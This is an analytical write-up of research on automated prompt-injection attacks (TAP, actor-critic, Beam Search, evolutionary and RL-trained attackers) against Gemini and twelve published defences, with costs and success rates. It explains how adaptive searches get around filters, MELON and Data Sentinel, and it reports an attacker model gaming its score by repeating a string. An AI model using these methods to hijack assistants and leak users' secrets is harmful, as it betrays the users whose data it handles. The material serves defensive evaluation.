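Log-probability is closer to what the attacker wants, but Shi and colleagues describe optimising the reward signal as a challenge in the actor-critic attack too. Part of the difficulty is that the probability of a function call is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so it falls as the secret gets longer, however readily the model complies. If a model copies each character correctly 99 percent of the time, it will copy a ten-character passport number correctly in 90 percent of cases but a 65-character reset token in only 52 percent. Reset tokens were harder to steal than the other secrets in all three attacks, and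 Shi and colleagues think length is the likely reason.

All of these scores are noisy because each step tests a trigger on only 25 to 50 conversations. If a trigger that works on 50 percent of users and one that works on 60 percent are each tested on a separate batch of 50, the worse trigger will score higher roughly one time in six. With batches of 25, this will happen roughly one time in four. Larger batches would reduce these mistakes but cost the attacker more.

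### Success and queries

For each setting, Shi and colleagues took the trigger with the highest success rate on the test conversations and counted the queries the search had used to find it.

| Attack | Success on 500 test conversations | Queries to reach the best trigger | Attack steps, at 25 to 50 queries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Above 94% in most settings, 12.4% in one | 1,080 to 4,860 | 22 to 194 |
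| Actor-critic | Broadly similar to TAP | 270 to 23,760 | 5 to 950 |
| Beam Search | Broadly similar to TAP | 12,519 to 250,375 | 250 to 10,015 |

The last column shows that the same number of queries can correspond to different numbers of steps. A search that took 2,700 queries ran for 108 steps if its batches held 25 conversations, or 54 if they held 50. The query counts rise in increments of 540 for TAP, 270 for the actor-critic attack and about 12,519 for Beam Search, so they seem to mark checkpoints in the search rather than the exact moment it found the trigger.

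TAP usually needed the fewest queries, even though it had the least information. It still used thousands, compared with the 12 to 29 that the original TAP averaged on most of its targets, mostly because each trigger was tested on a batch of 25 to 50 conversations. At that rate, 1,080 queries test only 22 to 43 triggers, so the injection search with the fewest queries tried about as many ideas as an ordinary jailbreak search.

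TAP's failure in one setting is the most useful result for anyone planning a test. Its best trigger there worked on 62 of the 500 conversations, or about 12 percent. But in every setting, including this one, at least one of the three attacks found a trigger that worked on more than 70 percent. A tester who had run only TAP would have wrongly concluded that Gemini was fairly safe in that setting.

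According to Labunets and colleagues, Google's earlier report on Gemini 1.5 described a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate texts. With 15 million queries and internal access, it produced triggers that leaked sensitive information in 0 to 9 percent of cases. It used 60 times as many queries as the longest Beam Search run and was much less successful, though the comparison is loose because Beam Search was run on a different model, Gemini 2.0. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues for making test attacks as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

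The method makes the attacks look slightly better and cheaper than they would be for a real attacker. Shi and colleagues chose the best trigger by its result on the test set and reported that same result, which favours triggers that got lucky. The effect is small because each attack produced fewer than 20 triggers per setting. Even if 20 triggers were equally good, the luckiest would beat their true success rate by about 4 percentage points when that rate is 50 percent, and by about 2 points when it is 95 percent.

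The effect on the number of queries needed is larger, because the query counts leave out those used to find the best trigger. Running 20 triggers on 500 conversations each takes 10,000 queries, twice as many as TAP's longest search. An attacker could use 50 conversations per trigger and send only 1,000 queries, but would pick the wrong trigger more often. The counts also stop at the best trigger, whereas an attacker who doesn't know that the search has peaked will keep sending queries.

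Google's results are for the best trigger, which also makes them hard to compare with the 4.7 percent success rate that Hofer and colleagues measured on GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues averaged over all triggers from four separate searches, and each trigger had to work with several attacker goals. When they counted a combination of tasks as broken if any attempt succeeded, the same attack's success rate rose to 30 percent. GPT-5 was probably much harder to attack than an undefended Gemini 2.0, but the two tests don't show by how much.

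Shi and colleagues also translated the triggers that TAP found for stealing passport numbers into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation lowered the success rate of 74 percent of the triggers, especially the most successful ones. Some weak triggers improved, most of all in Chinese. The search evidently tunes a trigger's wording as well as its idea, although readable triggers still work to some extent in other languages.

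### How much the feedback contributes

A Best-of-N attack tests whether searches of this kind succeed simply because they try many texts. It generates N variants of a text and keeps the best, without using one variant's result to write the next.

Shi and colleagues ran a Best-of-N attack for 100 steps and scored each step on 1,000 training conversations. That comes to 100,000 queries, about 20 times as many as TAP's longest search. Most of these queries went toward measuring success rates more precisely. With 1,000 conversations, the sampling error of a 50 percent success rate is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 7 to 10 points for batches of 25 to 50. This was an inefficient use of queries for an attack whose only strength is the number of variants it tries, because in batches of 50 the same 100,000 queries would have covered 2,000 variants instead of 100.

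Labunets and colleagues measured more directly what feedback adds. They took 40 existing injections and surrounded each with tokens that their search could change. One version of the search used the training loss to guide the changes, and the other used random numbers instead. Both kept the best result for each injection, so the random version was in effect a Best-of-N attack.

| Target | Original injections | Random changes | Changes guided by the loss |
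|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

Random changes produced a little under half of the total gain on both models. A defence that hid every score from the attacker would therefore have removed only the rest.

The number of queries can understate the size of a search. In the same study, Labunets and colleagues report 90 fine-tuning calls per injection, but each call scored 1,000 candidates, for a total of 90,000. That total is within the range of Google's Beam Search, although Google's triggers had to work on many conversations and these had to work on only one.

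### Checking the ten-dollar figure

Public prices offer a rough check on Shi and colleagues' figure of less than $10 for a highly successful trigger. In spring 2025, Google charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for this model. Assume that each query contains 2,000 tokens, to cover the function descriptions, the conversation and the email, and that the reply takes 100 tokens:

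cost per query = (2,000 × $0.10 + 100 × $0.40) / 1,000,000 = $0.00024

At that price, $10 buys about 41,700 queries. The prompt length is an assumption, so the table also gives the cost for 5,000-token prompts.

| Search | Queries | Cost with 2,000-token prompts | Cost with 5,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, shortest | 1,080 | $0.26 | $0.58 |
| TAP, longest | 4,860 | $1.17 | $2.62 |
| Actor-critic, shortest | 270 | $0.06 | $0.15 |
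| Actor-critic, longest | 23,760 | $5.70 | $12.83 |
| Beam Search, shortest | 12,519 | $3.00 | $6.76 |
| Beam Search, longest | 250,375 | $60.09 | $135.20 |

Every TAP search costs well under $10, and would stay under $10 until the prompts reached about 20,000 tokens. The longest actor-critic search stays under $10 if the prompts are shorter than about 3,800 tokens. Beam Search does so only in its cheaper settings. With 2,000-token prompts, three of its 12,519-query units cost $9.01 and four cost $12.02. The longest Beam Search run can't fit under $10 at list price. Even if the target produced no output, each prompt would have to be under 400 tokens, which is too short for a long conversation and an email. The $10 figure is therefore plausible for a good trigger in most settings, but it is not a ceiling on all three attacks.

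The table covers only the cost of calls to the target, but TAP and the actor-critic attack also use models to write and criticise triggers. TAP's longest search tested at most 194 triggers, which would take about 390 calls if each trigger needed one actor call and one critic call. If each call uses 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, these calls add about $0.20 with Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles. With the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at its spring 2025 price, they add $3.40, and the total is still below $10. On the same assumptions, the longest actor-critic search would need up to 1,900 calls. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, these would add almost $17, taking the total well over the $10 limit.

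When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the cheaper GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the success rate of their reusable triggers on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2 to 10.7 percent, while the rate for triggers written for a single task fell only from 44.6 to 36.6 percent. The attacker model's capability evidently matters more when a trigger has to work on many users.

Safety training can also obstruct the attacking model. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write injections, and sometimes wrote ones that warned the target not to trust them. Refusals of one kind or another spoiled about 47 percent of the searches that found no successful injection before Hofer and colleagues adjusted their set-up, and about 23 percent afterwards.

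The prices are a weak measure of security. Google also offered Gemini 2.0 Flash free of charge with lower rate limits, so an attacker willing to wait could have avoided paying. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Google has since listed Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 per million input tokens, seven and a half times the old rate. If the newer model were exactly as easy to attack, TAP's longest search would take the same number of queries, but its input would cost $7.29 instead of $0.97.

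The list price also doesn't give an outsider access to all three attacks. It pays for text replies, which are all that TAP needs, but the other two searches also need log-probabilities or a substitute for them. Labunets and colleagues obtained a substitute through fine-tuning, which Google didn't charge for, and their total for all attacks was also under $10. But one injection took 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

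### Between the core model and the product

Shi and colleagues attacked the core model in a controlled environment. The public version of Gemini 2.0 had further guardrails that could have blocked some of the triggers. The test also did not limit the rate of queries or monitor for suspicious ones. A provider that does monitor queries might close an account that sends a thousand variations on an email asking for someone's passport number. This protection applies mainly while the attacker is preparing, because an attacker who already has a trigger only has to send an email.

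The success rates also come from tests in which Gemini always retrieved the attacker's text and had the secret in the same conversation. In practice, the user may never ask about the attacker's email, or may not have mentioned a secret such as a passport number. If one user in five asked Gemini to summarise the email, and one in ten of those had a suitable secret in the conversation, a trigger with a 95 percent success rate would work on about 2 percent of recipients, which is still 1,900 victims for every 100,000 emails.

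## The same attacks against eight defences and a retrained Gemini 2.5

After breaking an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, Shi and colleagues added eight defences to it and repeated their three attacks. They report the results for one of their twelve settings, in which the attacker uses a plain-text trigger to try to leak the user's passport number through a calendar event. They also attacked Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections.

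### What the eight defences do

Four of the defences change the prompt, and the other four classify text or actions and block anything suspicious.

| Defence | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | Prompt | Shows Gemini sample injections with the correct responses |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Marks retrieved text so that Gemini can tell it apart from instructions |
| Paraphrasing | Prompt | Rewords retrieved text before Gemini reads it |
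| Warning | Prompt | Tells Gemini explicitly not to do what an injection would ask |
| Perplexity filter | Classifier | Blocks text that a language model finds too improbable |
| Injection classifier | Classifier | Looks for signs of an injection |
| Self-reflection | Classifier | Has the model review its own output for signs of an attack |
| User-instruction classifier | Classifier | Checks whether an action fits what the user asked for |

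Examples, markers and warnings all rely on Gemini to ignore the trigger. They encourage it to do so, but a sufficiently persuasive trigger can still succeed. Paraphrasing instead removes the attacker's exact wording. Translation had already weakened most of TAP's triggers, so rewording should weaken many too, but an attacker can search for an idea that still works when paraphrased.

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a text is. For a text of n tokens,

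perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × sum of log p over the tokens )

where p is the probability that the filter's language model gives to each token. If every token has a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random tokens of the kind that Beam Search adds might have probabilities nearer one in 10,000, which should make them easy to catch. But the formula averages over the whole text. If an email has 200 ordinary tokens and 20 random ones, its perplexity is only about 35, so a filter has to score short passages separately or set a limit that also blocks unusual but harmless emails. TAP and the actor-critic attack write ordinary prose, which gives the filter little to detect.

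The user-instruction classifier compares what Gemini is about to do with what the user asked for, so it doesn't need to recognise the attack. If the user asked for a summary and Gemini is about to share a passport number, the mismatch is suspicious however the attacker worded the trigger.

### Old triggers and new ones

Shi and colleagues tested each defence in two ways. In the static test, they took triggers that the searches had found on the undefended model and tried them on the defended one. In the adaptive test, they ran the searches again with the defence in place, so the scores reflected its effect.

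In principle, the adaptive test can't produce a weaker attack. Write S(x) for the chance that trigger x succeeds against the defended model, and x₀ for the trigger found without the defence. A perfect adaptive search returns the trigger with the highest S of all, and x₀ is one of the candidates, so

S(best trigger) ≥ S(x₀)

Apart from sampling error, the adaptive result can be lower only if the search missed something at least as good as a trigger the attacker already had. These three pairings show how far the two tests can disagree in either direction:

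| Defence | Attack | Static test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Actor-critic | 18% | 82% |
| In-context examples | TAP | 68% | 98% |
| Perplexity filter | TAP | 99.8% | 62.4% |

In the static test, Spotlighting blocked most of the actor-critic attack's triggers, which had been prepared without the defence in place, but it gave little protection once the attacker could practise against it. The in-context examples were less effective in the static test, and adaptation removed nearly all of their benefit. Google DeepMind says that self-reflection also became much less effective against adaptive attacks, and concludes that testing defences only against static attacks gives "a false sense of security".

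Across the 24 pairings of three attacks with eight defences, the adaptive attack did better in 15, worse in eight and exactly the same in one, Beam Search against the user-instruction classifier. The count alone is weak evidence that adaptation helps. If each of the 23 untied pairings were a coin toss, adaptation would come out ahead in 15 or more about one time in ten. The size of the changes is much better evidence, since a rise from 18 to 82 percent is far too large to be sampling error on a few hundred conversations.

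### When a defence misleads the search

The perplexity filter is nearly useless against TAP. The attack's success rate falls from 99.8 to 62.4 percent under adaptive attack only because the adaptive search found a less effective trigger. An attacker can still send the old trigger, which gets through almost every time.

Shi and colleagues warn that a defence can give the search a misleading signal. For example, if a filter replaces Gemini's output with a fixed notice, every blocked trigger has the same edit distance from the desired function call. TAP can't distinguish a trigger that worked on Gemini but narrowly failed the filter from one that failed at both. A filter can also push the search towards bland text that passes easily but doesn't make Gemini do anything. Obfuscated gradients misled attacks on image classifiers in the same way.

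Luck may also have contributed, since a search makes many random choices and another run could have ended with a much better trigger. TAP's readable triggers hardly ever set off the perplexity filter, so it is not obvious why the filter would disrupt a search for more of them. Repeating each search several times would show how much the results vary. Including the old triggers among the starting candidates would also help, because the search would then return either one of them or something better.

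Without those repeats, the safest way to judge a defence is by its worst result:

**worst case = highest success rate over the three attacks and both tests**

By this measure, the perplexity filter scores at least 99.8 percent, the in-context examples at least 98 percent and Spotlighting at least 82 percent. Only two of the eight defences have low scores, the warning at 10.8 percent and the user-instruction classifier at 3 percent. Even these figures are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, because a longer or better search might find a stronger trigger.

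### Two defences with low scores

A 3 percent success rate can still matter when attacks are cheap to send. In the earlier example of 100,000 emails, a trigger with a 95 percent success rate produced 1,900 victims. At 10.8 percent the number falls to 216, and at 3 percent to 60. To reach 1,900 victims at 3 percent, the attacker would have to send more than three million emails, which gives the provider many more chances to notice.

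Shi and colleagues have doubts about both defences, and the design of the test gives reason for caution. Every attack in it is meant to leak a secret, so a developer can write a warning against exactly that. Real attackers may want to delete a file, change a booking or plant false information in a summary. A warning broad enough to cover all of these is harder to write and more likely to stop Gemini from doing something the user wants.

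The test is even easier for the user-instruction classifier, because the user asks only for a summary, which never requires Gemini to share a passport number. It would be much harder if the user had said, "Read the email from my travel agent and do what it asks." That request authorises actions that only the email specifies, so the classifier must either allow them and risk letting an injection through, or block them and make the assistant useless for the task.

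False alarms also add up over long tasks. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1 percent of legitimate actions and a task needs 20 of them, it will interrupt about 18 percent of tasks, assuming the errors are independent. Shi and colleagues measured how much defences reduce usefulness, but on the older Gemini 1.5 and alongside static attacks. We can't tell from those measurements whether a defence that withstands an adaptive attack on Gemini 2.0 is worth the loss of usefulness on that model.

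### Training Gemini 2.5 on its own attacks

Google also tried to make the model itself more resistant. Newer models are not automatically harder to inject. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, finds that Gemini 2.0 Flash resisted the actor-critic attack and Beam Search better than Gemini 1.5 Flash did. But TAP, which already had a very high success rate against 1.5 Flash, succeeded even more often against 2.0 Flash. The report suggests that TAP does well because it invents creative scenarios such as role-play.

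A low success rate can also mean that the model is too weak to carry out the attack. TAP and the actor-critic attack succeeded less often against the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite than against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and *Gemini 2.5* attributes this mainly to Flash-Lite's limited capability. A tester can check for this by having the user directly request the function call that the injection is meant to trigger. If the model also fails at that, its failure to follow the injection isn't evidence that it is secure.

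Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks, a method known as adversarial training. Google's automated searches first generated effective injections in a large set of realistic scenarios. For each injection, the training example showed Gemini ignoring the planted instruction and answering the user's original request. Google DeepMind says this did not significantly reduce the model's performance on normal tasks.

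The success rate of the old triggers fell from 92 to 18 percent. In a static test, that would have been the end of the matter, and Google could have reported that training had stopped four-fifths of successful attacks. But Shi and colleagues then ran new searches against the trained model:

| Attack on the trained model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Old triggers | 18% |
| New TAP search, email | 53.6% |
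| New TAP search, calendar | 94.6% |
| New TAP search, with the warning added | 6.2% |

Each of the new searches on email and calendar took 2,160 queries to reach its best trigger. On the undefended Gemini 2.0, TAP had needed between 1,080 and 4,860, so the training did not make the search noticeably longer. With 2,000-token prompts, 2,160 queries cost about 52 cents at Gemini 2.0's old list price. Gemini 2.5 had different prices, but using the same price for both models separates the effect of the training from that of Google's pricing.

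Training made the resulting trigger less effective on email. With a trigger that works 53.6 percent of the time, an attacker has to reach about 1.8 times as many people to get the same number of victims as with one that works 95 percent of the time. Training had no clear benefit on calendar events, where the 94.6 percent success rate was about what TAP achieved in most settings on the undefended model. The gap could mean that the training examples resembled the email attacks more closely, or that the search was lucky on calendar events and unlucky on email.

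Beam Search almost completely failed against the trained model. This is some evidence that Gemini had learned to ignore instructions followed by gibberish, but training could also have hidden the signal that the search relies on, which is the probability of the harmful function call. If that probability is extremely small for every plain request, random tokens may never raise it enough for the attack to work, even though a different kind of trigger would succeed. TAP's results show that such triggers existed. If Google had tested only with Beam Search, it would have greatly overestimated how much the training helped.

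The best result came from adding the warning to the trained model, which lowered TAP's success rate to 6.2 percent. It is unclear how much the training contributed, because the warning alone had held every attack on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8 percent or less. The two figures are also hard to compare, since 10.8 percent is the highest of six results on one model and 6.2 percent is the result of a single attack on another. Against TAP, the warning, which adds only a sentence or two to the prompt, was more effective than adversarial training alone.

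### What has followed on later Gemini models

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*, from June 2025, describes five layers of protection that Google uses for Gemini in addition to training. Classifiers look for malicious content, and added security instructions tell the model to keep to the user's task, much as the warning did. Other measures remove suspicious links and images, ask the user to confirm risky actions, and notify the user when Google has blocked an attack.

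Several layers should be harder to break than one, but testers can't calculate their combined strength by multiplying success rates. If the warning let through 10.8 percent of attacks and the user-instruction classifier 3 percent, multiplication would give about 0.3 percent, which assumes the two defences fail independently. An attacker who optimises against both at once will look for attacks that beat both, so only an adaptive attack on the whole combination can measure its strength.

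In April 2026, Google described prompt injection as a problem that developers have to keep working on. Google keeps looking for new attacks with human red-teamers and automated searches. This fits the results on Gemini 2.5, where training worked much better against old triggers than against new ones.

Outside tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 remained more vulnerable to prompt injection than its competitors. *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, with a success rate of 8.5 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for the most resistant model. This 17-fold gap is more informative than a comparison between the 8.5 percent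 and TAP's 53.6 percent. The competition's rate counts every attempt, whereas TAP's is for the best trigger after a search, so the two are not comparable.

Newer models are also vulnerable. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attack success rates in another Gray Swan test reached 92 percent for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In the same test, a single strong attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, but at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6 percent of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63 percent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99 percent. Some cases evidently resist repeated attacks while others give way quickly, so a defender can't predict from the single-attempt rate how a model will do against a persistent attacker.

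Gemini 3 Pro was also vulnerable to attacks optimised on a different model. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an attacker model developed injections against GPT-5.1, and the researchers then tried them on other models. The injections succeeded 60.0 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, but only 40.4 percent on GPT-5.2 and 35.9 percent on GPT-5.4. They worked better on Gemini even though the other two models are more closely related to GPT-5.1, which suggests that Gemini was less resistant to this kind of injection. An attacker could have prepared them without sending Google any suspicious queries.

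The evidence on injection is thinner for the Gemini 4 models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from October, tests robustness to jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological misuse. Good results there would not establish resistance to injection. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes itself as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on a later model, Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss. If it is right, Carbon resists the attacks in every other known benchmark, which would be a real improvement on Gemini 3 Pro. But where those benchmarks use fixed attacks, their failure does not show that new attacks would fail too. Old triggers had an 18 percent success rate on Gemini 2.5, and a new search raised that to 94.6 percent on calendar events.

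## Twelve published defences under search, reinforcement learning and human attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, attacked twelve published defences from companies and academic teams. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search not adapted to the defence. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

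| Defence | Type | How it works | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Adds markers that separate instructions from retrieved text | Search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Repeats the user's request after the retrieved text | Search |
| RPO | Prompt | Adds a text optimised to stop known jailbreaks | Trained attacker, gradient |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Trains the model on jailbreaks | Trained attacker |
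| StruQ | Training | Trains the model to ignore instructions inside data | Trained attacker |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Trains Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to ignore injections | Search |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard | Filter | Small open classifiers that look for injections | Search |
| Model Armor | Filter | A proprietary Google filter | Search |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Checks whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Trained attacker |
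| MELON | Secret | Runs the assistant a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | Search |

The two "secret" defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, and the other ten target prompt injections. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and generally followed the test its inventors had used. The success rates therefore show whether a defence fails, but they can't be used to rank the twelve.

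### A search that evolves its triggers

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a popular benchmark for assistants that use tools such as email, calendars and Slack. Each scenario pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks who is coming to an event, and the attacker has planted a note in the calendar entry to make the assistant email a stranger. Software then checks whether the assistant did what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo's own attacks are static, and defences soon beat them. The MetaSecAlign paper reported that these attacks succeeded only 2 percent of the time.

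The researchers replaced these static attacks with an evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of candidate triggers, alters some of them and keeps the alterations that help. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, makes the alterations, whereas older genetic algorithms make them at random. In each round the model receives a selection of earlier triggers, with their scores and the target's responses, and writes eight new ones. The search runs each new trigger on the target, a critic model rates the outcome from 1 to 10, and the trigger joins the pool. The search stops at 800 queries, or 100 rounds.

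A pool that keeps only the highest scorers can fill up with near-copies of one idea. To prevent this, the researchers divided the pool into cells by the length of a trigger and how much it differs from the others, and each cell keeps only its best trigger. A long, unusual trigger with a score of 4 keeps its place even if several short, conventional ones score 6, and a later round may improve it. TAP lacks this protection because it ranks all its prompts together and keeps the top few. The divided pool worked better than a simpler pool without cells in a few settings, but the researchers doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much.

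Google's adaptive tests had shown that a filter can mislead a search, because the attacker may not learn how close a blocked attack came to succeeding. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the attacker the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. A trigger that lowers the filter's confidence from 99 to 70 percent then counts as progress, even if the filter still blocks it. Real attackers could get the same scores from any filter they can download, including three of the four here.

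### Results on AgentDojo

The researchers ran the search on 80 scenarios and four target models, two of which are shown in the table. "Queries" is the median number needed for the first success, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded. The last column is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed with the defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Queries | GPT-5 Mini, search | Queries | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
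|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 | 58% |

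Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in every scenario, typically in its second round of eight triggers. Across all four models and all defences, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110. Google's earlier searches mostly took thousands of queries, largely because each trigger had to work on many conversations, while a trigger here has to work in only one scenario.

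GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant model. The static attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in 47 to 81 percent of scenarios. The headline figure of more than 90 percent therefore comes from the other models. Nasr and colleagues expect that several parallel runs per scenario would raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini substantially. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so starting new runs would probably help more than extending existing ones.

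The researchers conclude that the prompt defences add no robustness, but their results for GPT-5 Mini suggest otherwise. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on that model from 75 to 47 percent, or by about 22 scenarios out of 80, which is too many to be chance. It made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be because markers help a model that already tends to resist injections, though a stronger search might have removed the difference.

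Training the model against injections made the search slower but hardly less successful. On the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the static attack worked in 35 percent of scenarios and the search in all of them, with a median of 14 queries. On MetaSecAlign, the same model after the training, the static attack worked in only 5 percent, but the search still succeeded in 96 percent, with a median of 37 queries. A test using only the static attack would suggest that the training removed six-sevenths of the risk, when the search needed only about three more rounds.

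PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, with attack success rates of 49 to 71 percent depending on the model. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74 to 39 percent, so part of its protection comes from blocking harmless material. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would stay as robust if a developer relaxed it enough to make it usable. PromptGuard, by contrast, barely affected ordinary tasks but did little to stop the search.

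Protect AI's figure of 81 percent on GPT-5 Mini and the 75 percent without any defence cover different sets of scenarios, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the filter helps attackers. Protect AI sometimes mistakes the secret that the attacker wants for an attack and deletes it, which makes the theft impossible. The researchers left those goals out of Protect AI's results.

Unlike the filters, MELON runs the assistant twice. In the first run, the assistant carries out the user's task and MELON records its actions. In the second, the assistant gets the same retrieved text, but a request to summarise replaces the user's request. An action that appears in both runs probably came from the text and not from the user, so MELON treats it as an injection. On Llama 3.3, the search beat MELON in 76 percent of scenarios without a description of its design, because some triggers happened to cause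 the harmful action only in the first run. When the researchers gave the attacker model a full description of MELON, it soon wrote triggers that do nothing harmful when the task is a summary, and the success rate rose to 95 percent. MELON's design had already been published, and under Kerckhoffs' principle a defence's security should never depend on keeping its design secret.

### Training the attacker

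The evolutionary search, like Google's actor-critic attack, leaves the attacker model's weights unchanged. All the information gained about a target is in the text of earlier attempts, and the attack starts with none on the next target. Against RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, Nasr and colleagues instead trained the attacker model, so that successful attempts changed its weights.

In each training session, the attacker model makes five attempts at writing a trigger. After each attempt, it sees the target's response and a score, and reflects on both before trying again. This loop resembles Google's actor-critic attack. The session's score is the best of the five. The attacker model runs 32 independent sessions on the same test case. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method used in *Learning to Inject*, then compares the sessions to update the attacker model's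 weights.

Suppose one session out of 32 scores 1 and the others score 0. The earlier formula gives the successful session an advantage of about +5.6 and each of the others about −0.2, so a single lucky success strongly influences the attacker model. If all 32 score 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

This makes robust targets hard to train against. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) calls a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each of K attempts succeeds with probability s, then

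**chance of an informative group = 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K**

The subtracted terms are the chances that all K attempts fail and that all K succeed. With 32 attempts and a 10 percent success rate, about 97 percent of groups are informative. The figure falls to 28 percent at a success rate of 1 percent and to 3 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent. An untrained attacker facing a robust frontier model may therefore never start learning, even though it would improve quickly after its first few successes.

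Nasr and colleagues reduced this problem by using graded scores. For StruQ, the score was the target model's perplexity on the output they wanted. For RPO and Circuit Breakers, they combined perplexity with a classifier's rating of how harmful the response was. Perplexity requires access to the target's probabilities, so these attacks were at least grey-box. But *PISmith* (2026) describes training an attacker model with GRPO using only the target's responses and a yes-or-no reward, which can still produce uninformative groups.

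The researchers also used an attacker model with no safety training, so it wouldn't refuse to write attacks, and let it read the methods section of the paper behind each defence. The attacker succeeded on 98 percent of requests against RPO, compared with 96 percent for a gradient attack based on GCG, and on all requests against Circuit Breakers. It also beat StruQ in every case, although there it only had to make the model print a chosen phrase instead of answering the user's question.

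StruQ was also the defence where the attacker model gamed its score by repeating a string. It could do this because one version of the test let it choose both the target phrase and the text around it. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to keep such cases out of their results.

Data Sentinel was designed to detect injections from adaptive attackers. Before the main model reads an input, a detector model receives the same input along with an instruction to ignore it and repeat a secret key. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the input probably contains an injection that overrode the instruction. The detector was trained against attacks that tried to evade it, and it reportedly missed almost none.

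The attacker had to turn one task into another, for example by making a model that should judge the sentiment of a text decide whether the text was spam. The attacker model's early triggers were crude and all scored badly. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, then improved rapidly. Its final trigger redefined the task instead of telling the model to abandon it, so the detector still repeated its key. The main model then performed the attacker's tasks with more than 80 percent accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence. Against the other defences, the score rose more gradually.

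Training uses many more queries up front than the search. Each update takes 32 × 5 = 160 queries per test case, so ten updates take 1,600, twice the search's limit. But the attacker can reuse the trained model. Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained an attacker that persuades a tool-using assistant to misuse its tools through conversation alone. Training raised its success rate from 1.7 to 67.0 percent on very hard tasks that were not in its training set. On the tasks it could solve, the expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3. Without further training, it also succeeded 56.0 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39.2 percent on a small version of MetaSecAlign. A defender who counts only attempts on a live service would see one or two and miss all the earlier training.

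### Five hundred people against one search

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants faced 40 challenges, each with an AgentDojo scenario, a model and in many cases a defence. They typed an injection, then saw the assistant's actions and whether the injection had succeeded. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest successful injection on each challenge won $200.

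The search and the contest shared 29 scenarios, each of which included the model and the defence. In each scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. The best contestant needed as few as 50 queries, while the search used up to 800. Taken at face value, these results mean people are more successful and more efficient than the automated attack.

The researchers warn against reading it that way. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, and up to 500 people tried independently, while the search ran only once. The query limit also applied to each person separately, so 200 people with 50 queries each could have used 10,000 queries on one scenario, far more than the search.

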